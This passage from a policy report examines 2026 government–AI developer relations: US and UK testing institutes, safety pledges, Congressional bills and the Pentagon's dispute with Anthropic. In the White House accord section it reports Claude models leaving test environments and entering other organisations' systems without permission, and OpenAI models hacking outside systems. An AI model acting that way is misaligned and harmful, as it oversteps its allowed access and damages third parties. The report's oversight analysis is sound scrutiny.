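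The comparison is imperfect because a jailbreak is usually harder to repair than an ordinary software bug. Even so, Anthropic reported no fix that would have satisfied the government, and it's unclear whether anyone had told the company what the government would accept.

Two weeks later, the US government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

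The American government cannot delay a release under its testing agreements, but it may be able to under export law. That must affect how companies see the "voluntary" review. A developer might cooperate more readily in the hope of avoiding a surprise like Anthropic's, or it might conclude that cooperation had helped Anthropic very little. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the episode would affect compliance.

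Anthropic supports letting government block unsafe models, provided that a statute grants the power and the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The American centre in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, testing in the United States was still voluntary, and the body in charge of it was struggling. It had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order.

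ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes the centre as a tiny division with funding of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

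In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

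Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Both could happen. The critics' worry is harder to dismiss because the centre has stopped publishing its results, so outsiders can't compare them with those of other testers and notice if something is missing.

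OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre tests OpenAI's own models. OpenAI could benefit from this, because a competent federal tester can reassure customers and also tests OpenAI's competitors.

### Britain needs Washington's consent

Britain's institute appears stronger than its American counterpart, with a budget about eight times as large, or roughly $80 million a year, by the Associated Press's comparison. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a narrower remit. It had tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and nothing in the 2024 agreements suggested that the American government would object to this.

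In late September 2026 the White House asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before American officials had reviewed them. The aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes a simpler explanation, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

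The companies complied with Washington's request. Anthropic restricted the British institute's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which cited Politico. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to the British. Washington's request therefore may not fully explain the restriction.

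The American argument has some merit. If a new model can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, a government whose systems are exposed would understandably want a head start on repairs. But Britain is a close ally, and its testers had been working alongside the Americans for more than two years. The British team also has eight times the budget of the American one and is likely to find things the Americans miss.

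The request lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed it and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The practical damage was probably small. But the British now know that their access depends on permission from both the company and its government, and that either can withdraw it without breaching a contract.

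### The Alignment Project

Britain also funds research that doesn't depend on early access to a particular model. The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. In February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million available and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

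OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth of the total. That is roughly seven times what it had offered in 2023 for experiments in democratic input. The other backers are a mixture:

| Type | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |
| Public bodies and research institutes | UK Research and Innovation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
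| Philanthropies and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The British announcement gives a figure only for OpenAI's share, so we can't tell how much of the money is public. Researchers also get computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists. For an academic, the computing power may matter as much as the grant, because experiments on large models are expensive.

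One advantage of sending the companies' money through a public institute is that a professor who wants to show that OpenAI's preferred safety method doesn't work can apply to the British government instead of to OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, similarly said in the announcement that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

The separation is incomplete, though. The project's advisory board includes Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It also includes Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer and prominent critic of the race to build more powerful systems, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the independent research group Redwood Research. It would be hard to assemble experts on this subject with no ties to the developers, but publishing how the board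 handles conflicts of interest would help.

The fund requires much less of the companies than testing does. OpenAI doesn't have to open an unreleased model, listen to bad news about it or change a launch date. It can use any better method that a grant produces, and if the result is embarrassing, it has lost only an amount it can easily afford.

### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

Australia has a much broader agreement with a single company, Anthropic. This memorandum of understanding is the first deal under the country's National AI Plan. The Australian government describes such deals as high-level and not legally binding, and is open to similar ones with other companies.

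According to the government's summary, Anthropic will explore expanding in Australia and support research and training there. It will also help study AI's effects on the economy and the country's future infrastructure needs, follow the government's expectations for data centres, and look for ways to work with the public service.

The remaining item contains the safety duties, which commit Anthropic to work with the Australian government and its AI Safety Institute on AI safety, hold technical exchanges with them, and help them understand emerging risks. The summary includes no right to test models before release, no deadline, and no promise to fix problems.

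"Technical exchanges" could cover almost anything from a joint experiment to a video call, but a new institute could still learn a lot from them. Tang's contacts with OpenAI lapsed when the minister left, whereas a memorandum at least gives the next official a reason to contact Anthropic about the next exchange.

In the Australian document, safety competes with other aims. The government wants Anthropic to invest in the country, and it writes approvingly of the company's new Sydney office and of how much Australians use Claude. Officials hoping for a data centre may be reluctant to complain about a model. The American testing agreements are narrower, so it is easier to tell whether the parties are keeping to them.

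### What each side brings

No government can test a model early without the developer's help, because the developer has the model. The governments that obtained access had something to offer in return.

| | US and UK bodies | Developers | Taiwan's AIEC in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Classified information about weapons and cyberattacks (mainly the US); experience of testing rival companies' models | How the model and its safeguards work | How people in Taiwan speak and what they care about |
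| People | Security and weapons specialists, some with clearance | Engineers who can repair what the testers find | Staff of a centre that had been open for four months |
| Money | $10 million a year in the US, about eight times that in the UK | The cost of supporting tests; £5.6 million from OpenAI for alignment research | A public budget; no payment offered to developers |
| Models and computing | Secure facilities for classified tests; computing power for researchers | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and the computers that run them | Its own tests, and any open model it could download |

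Classified knowledge is the hardest part of a government's contribution to replace. A company can't write a good test of whether its chatbot would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, because the people who know the right answers aren't allowed to disclose them. In 2025 Anthropic described how it worked around this with the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency drew up a list of warning signs it could share without revealing secrets, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations from ordinary questions about nuclear energy or history.

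The United States has obtained the widest access on a very small budget because it has power over the developers. They are American companies, the government is a large potential customer, and it can cause them serious trouble, as it did to Anthropic in June. Britain has much less power over OpenAI or Anthropic, and relied more on spending early and hiring people whose findings the companies wanted. That is encouraging for other countries, although few of them will spend $80 million a year.

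AIEC had neither advantage. Its vocabulary test was sensible, but a wrong answer wouldn't alarm a developer's board or bring down a power grid, so the companies could put off the request with little consequence.

Taiwan might have got further with a different offer, such as the hub for vulnerability reports that Tang had suggested to OpenAI. The country constantly deals with Chinese hacking and propaganda, so it could give OpenAI evidence about how attackers actually use AI, which a developer in San Francisco would find hard to collect alone. A vocabulary test could not have got Taiwan much more than OpenAI's tentative offer of something like its researcher programme.

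## Safety pledges signed with governments

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed four major safety pledges since 2023, two with the White House and two with wider groups of governments. Unlike a testing agreement, which gives officials a model to examine, a pledge is only a signed promise about what the company will do. None of the four carries a legal penalty, and it's often hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

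### What makes a pledge checkable

A safety pledge is easier to check and enforce when it specifies an action, a deadline, who will check it and a consequence for breaking it. For example, a company could promise to publish its safety results for every new model within 30 days of release. It could also agree that Britain's AI Security Institute will announce each January whether it did so, and that it will pay £5 million for every missing report. If the company said only that it was committed to testing its models responsibly, nobody could ever show that it had broken its promise.

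If a pledge states an action and a date, outsiders can tell whether the company has kept its word. Naming a checker makes checking someone's job, so it doesn't depend on a researcher choosing to do it. A consequence doesn't make a pledge any easier to check, but without one the company loses little if it fails the check. The consequence needn't be a fine. When Tang promised to answer the ten most widely supported statements in a consultation, the consequence of not answering was that people would stop taking part.

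No pledge in this table passes all four tests.

| Pledge | Specific action | Date | Named checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | In places, such as rewards for reporting flaws; elsewhere as vague as "protecting children" | None | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | February 2025, for publication | None | None |
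| White House accord, September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits, described in general terms | None at signing | An outside auditor, not named | None beyond being "morally binding" |
| Deadlines for the accord, December 2026 | Form a team, hire an auditor, announce a roadmap, set standards, review compliance | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The same auditor, still not named | None |
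| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents | None | None | None |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their own models for flaws by attacking them, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Microsoft restated part of this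 pledge when it answered Tang's requests in April 2024.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the companies had kept the eight commitments. It turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators with wording taken from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They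 agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. OpenAI's missing points included those for detecting insider threats and reporting its model's limitations. Anthropic missed six points, including all three for the commitment on society's greatest challenges.

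Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The general promise to share information seems to have led to action only where a company also made a separate agreement with a particular agency.

The companies scored poorly on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, a difference due entirely to Palantir, which scores zero in one place and full marks in the other. The companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images, but their 92% average is inflated because companies that made neither usually got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment and fits with how readily companies told Taiwan they would use provenance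 signatures.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not everything they did. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose this would score zero, though there are reasonable security grounds for not disclosing it. The researchers also awarded some points generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

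The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without a pledge. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but a company that sells a model would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after signing on what they did about each promise and whether they changed anything because of it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page is useful, although Anthropic is assessing its own conduct there.

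### Seoul and the vanishing pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to manage severe risks from their most capable models. Four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to explain what it would do if a model reached them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

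As written, this commitment is much stronger than anything in the 2023 pledge. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitment named nobody else to decide whether a model had crossed one.

The checkable part of the pledge was a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Compliance improved a little afterwards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But as of November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, still hadn't published one.

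A company can publish a safety framework and still commit to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural because they were comparing a young field with industries like aviation and nuclear power that have managed risk for decades. They were more concerned that the wording was often too vague to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done it.

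In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". The institute gave Anthropic a C+ for safety and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

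The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", so these grades come from a critic. But the retreat is to be expected given how the pledge works. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are far below the threshold but gets harder to keep as they approach it, and the company can change the document that contains the promise.

### The White House accord of September 2026

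On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the accord isn't limited to future systems smarter than any human.

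The text fits on one page. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after deployment, including risks to do with cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
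2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

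The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

The accord's line about hacking was a fairly direct response to recent incidents, by the standards of such documents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

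Trump called the accord "morally binding". He compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

A company might still hesitate to annoy this White House after the June directive against Anthropic's models. Breaking the accord could therefore have a consequence, but nobody can predict what it would be or which breach would cause it, so the risk is a weak incentive to keep any particular promise.

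The four layers are sensible. Banks have organised risk control in much the same way for years, with one group running the controls and others checking them. But a bank's regulator can demand the results and punish the bank. Under the accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the text doesn't require the company to show them to the government or the public.

The board committee could still do some good. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Lessig had described the same problem at Facebook. If auditors had reported directly to independent directors, the warnings might have bypassed those executives. The benefit would depend on how independent the directors were and whether they understood what they were reading.

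### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when officials from the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. The Force is a government task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

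The deadlines below are from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The December list includes SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must finish |
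| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far away the timeline may end |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What counts as the minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the committee doesn't meet, or meets and finds a breach |

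This is an improvement because by New Year's Day a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will look foolish. In the other three pledges, only the publication date for the Seoul frameworks was as easy to ask about.

However, the deadlines mostly cover the easy commitments. A developer that already has a safety team might meet the first deadline by renaming it. For the board, each company promises only that it "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before any minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without standards to audit against.

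The companies also choose their own auditors. Ordinary companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow accounting standards that somebody else wrote, and the company has to publish the result. An AI developer can write the standard, decide what the auditor sees and keep the report private. All six companies could meet every deadline without anyone outside learning whether their controls work.

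Some of these gaps may close quickly. Without an act of Congress, Clayton's task force could publish a list of qualified auditors or ask for a one-page summary of each audit by a fixed date.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

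The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French presidency, differs from the accord mainly in that it covers what companies owe each other and the rest of the world, as well as what happens inside a company. Its signatories promise alerts about serious incidents, mechanisms for shutting systems down, and outside testing "where appropriate". The Call's stated aim is AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Usefulness and wide availability could easily take priority when they conflict with safety and security.

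The alerts resemble the reporting hub that Tang proposed to OpenAI in October 2023. Three years later, OpenAI has signed a promise to share warnings. This is some progress, but the Call sets no date for it and no common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" presumably lets each company decide when outside testing is needed.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power. That criticism is fair, and the missing signatories make the problem worse. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the Dutch government's copy of the text, argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone. But the United States and China, which have the most power over frontier developers, did not sign. An alert system without Google and Meta would also leave out two of the companies most likely to have something to report.

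OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, Google and Meta signed only the American one, and Microsoft signed only the one in Paris. If the companies' policies begin to differ, it will be hard to tell whether the pledges contributed.

### The case for pledges

Pledges have the advantage of speed. The White House got the accord signed on the day of a single meeting, while Congress had spent years failing to agree on a federal AI law. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. A pledge can be signed soon enough to cover the current year's models. Zuckerberg argued more modestly that the accord was a start and not "the only thing we will ever do". Amodei, who has called for slowing frontier development, also called it "a start".

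Wang and colleagues, who are mostly critical of pledges, set out the case for flexibility. Under a voluntary scheme, companies can try different ways of reaching a goal, aim for more than the minimum a court would accept, and use one approach in countries with very different laws. This matters because nobody yet knows the best way to test a model, and a law that fixed the tests of 2023 would now be out of date.

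*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation. Londono calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Trump's own reason for this approach was that the models are "very complex" and outsiders would find it hard to get into them. Government testing counts against this, since the American centre's team found an attack on ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had missed.

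A more persuasive argument for pledges is that they can serve as first drafts of laws. The companies meant their 2023 commitments to last only until regulation arrived. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds the Seoul frameworks into its reporting requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing that law, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI policy around the world.

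The law's million-dollar penalty is very little to OpenAI or Google, but the Seoul pledge had no penalty. Legislators could write the law more easily because a dozen companies had already shown what a framework looked like.

### The case against

The simplest objection to these pledges is that companies face no penalty for breaking them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said in response to the accord that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. In Pascal's view, the companies make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences, a situation that a pledge does not change.

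Taiwan's experience with scam advertisements supports Pascal, since Meta rushed to comply there only when the possible fines outgrew its local profit.

A company can benefit from a safety pledge it doesn't keep, because it gets good publicity on the day it signs and few people check a year later. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project wants governments and civil society to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that signing can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

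Pledges can also take the place of law. Basu writes that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, and Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. A legislator who wants to avoid voting on a difficult bill can now point to the signed accord and suggest waiting to see how it works.

It's hard to prove that a pledge has prevented a law, because Congress was stuck long before the accord. California passed its law after two rounds of pledges, so pledges don't always prevent legislation. Whether they do depends largely on what the government wants. The Biden White House presented its commitments as a step towards legislation, and Taiwan was already drafting its anti-fraud law when Tang asked the four companies for promises. Trump wants the companies to police themselves, so the accord raises a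 more serious worry about pledges replacing laws than the 2023 pledge did.

Microsoft has signed several safety pledges, but it has also made one of the strongest statements against relying on them. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) says that government testing of the most advanced models before release should now be "mandatory under the rule of law", and describes AI development as a race "being run without rules". Microsoft has commercial reasons to want its rivals tested too, and a big company can afford compliance more easily than a small one, but its call for mandatory testing still suggests that it doesn't expect voluntary pledges to be enough.

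### Nobody asked the public

Chief executives and heads of government agreed on these pledges. The public did not choose the subjects or vote on the wording, and was not promised a reply. The alignment assemblies gave people little power, but they let participants add ideas to the list.

The pledges also leave out much of what people have asked for when consulted. Participants in Taiwan's 2024 poll wanted large fines, and the Americans in Anthropic's survey favoured legal liability for AI companies. The accord includes neither and leaves nearly every decision to the companies.

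A public process could fit into this quite easily. The six companies have to write minimum standards by the end of January, and an assembly could help decide which failures those standards should treat as serious. The companies could also publish a short version of each audit and promise to answer the public's ten most popular questions about it, as Tang used to do.

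## Where governments and developers part

Dario Amodei signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, four days after a federal appeals court had ruled that the Pentagon could keep treating Anthropic as a security risk. The government was removing Anthropic's products from its military systems while seeking the company's promises on safety.

A government that works with a developer on safety usually also deals with it as a lawmaker, a buyer of AI and a guardian of national security. Taiwan had a small version of this problem in April 2024, when Tang asked four companies for voluntary promises while preparing to regulate two of them. The problem is much bigger in the United States because most of the leading developers are American, and the federal government can be their regulator, customer and security authority at the same time.

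### Three bills in Congress

By the start of December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It relies on independent audits and reporting, and Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

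Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which a developer can release several new models.

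If officials can only block releases, a company may release its model unless they act in time. Requiring approval makes the company wait for their decision, which gives the regulator more power but also requires more staff. A regulator as weak as the Commerce Department's testing centre would probably miss dangerous models if it could only block releases, and delay harmless ones if it had to approve them.

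In September, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also supported the FRONTIER Act's audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

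An evaluation gate isn't necessarily government approval, though. It depends on who decides whether the model has passed.

Anthropic has also called for mandatory independent testing, and it could accept a law that let the government block dangerous models if the process was fair. Its view of each of the three bills is less clear.

Liability is harder for the companies. OpenAI's September list of measures didn't include it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to take a position on it in 2024 because of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments to shift the bill's emphasis from enforcing standards in advance to holding a developer responsible after a catastrophe, with the quality of the developer's safety plan affecting how liable it was.

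| Measure | What the companies accept voluntarily | What they have said about a law |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Early government testing, after which the company decides | OpenAI wants evaluation before release; Anthropic would accept a statutory power to block |
| Government evaluators inside the company | Government access to models, and an outside auditor that the company chooses | Both support compulsory independent assessment, which needn't involve government staff on the premises |
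| Liability for a model's unintended actions | Nothing | Absent from OpenAI's September list; Anthropic favoured a form of it for catastrophes in 2024 |

The companies mostly want the law to require what they already do, and to make their competitors do it too. This is reasonable, because a developer that spends a month on testing falls behind one that doesn't, and only a law can remove that disadvantage.

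The SAFE AI Act would go further than the accord. If Claude models got into another organisation's systems again, that organisation could presumably sue Anthropic, which the accord gives it no right to do. A developer might reasonably object that it can't foresee everything an agent will do, especially if a customer gave the agent careless instructions, but the organisation whose system was broken into had even less control over the agent.

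Legislators have good reasons not to leave AI safety to the companies, since a company can withdraw from a testing agreement and several developers have already weakened their promises to pause. Still, House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September and none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). None of the three proposals had become law by early December, and the president preferred self-regulation. The companies can therefore support compulsory rules with little immediate consequence. Their support will be easier to judge when a bill is close to passing and they have to say which clauses they want removed.

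### The Pentagon and Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department began over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

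President Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was worried the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. A lawful use can still be a bad idea if the model isn't reliable enough for it, and the developer often knows most about how reliable the model is.

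The Pentagon argued, in effect, that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Amodei, unlike a president, can't be voted out. The department also had a more practical fear, which the appeals court accepted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model wouldn't perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

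Developers make models safer partly by training them to refuse some requests, and government testers report models that refuse too little. A military customer can see this control over the model as a way for the developer to disable a tool the military depends on. Both views are correct, and a developer that gave up the control to reassure the customer would not satisfy the testers.

The courts have ruled differently, partly because the government used two legal routes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public. The measures she struck down included an order for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with the company, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

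The other case, in Washington, concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, which can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump. Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and pointed out that another court had found the parallel designation unlawful.

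On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic made two arguments: that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon declined to comment. The court apparently hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case. It cited three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings for the executive.

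By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. iNews24, a South Korean news site, cited a BBC report from 5 October that the removal had taken about two months longer than planned because so many systems contained the model. Meanwhile, the department had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic might clear its name in court and still not regain the Pentagon as a customer.

Lin's distinction seems right. Any customer may reject a supplier's terms, but few can also tell other companies to stop dealing with that supplier. If a government does that to a developer over its safety limits, other developers will notice. In an earlier order from March, Lin mentioned warnings that the measures would discourage open discussion of AI safety.

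The dispute didn't end the testing. By May, two months after the Pentagon's decision, the Commerce Department's centre had renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Departments of the same government can disagree about whether a developer is a partner.

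### The code-breaking request

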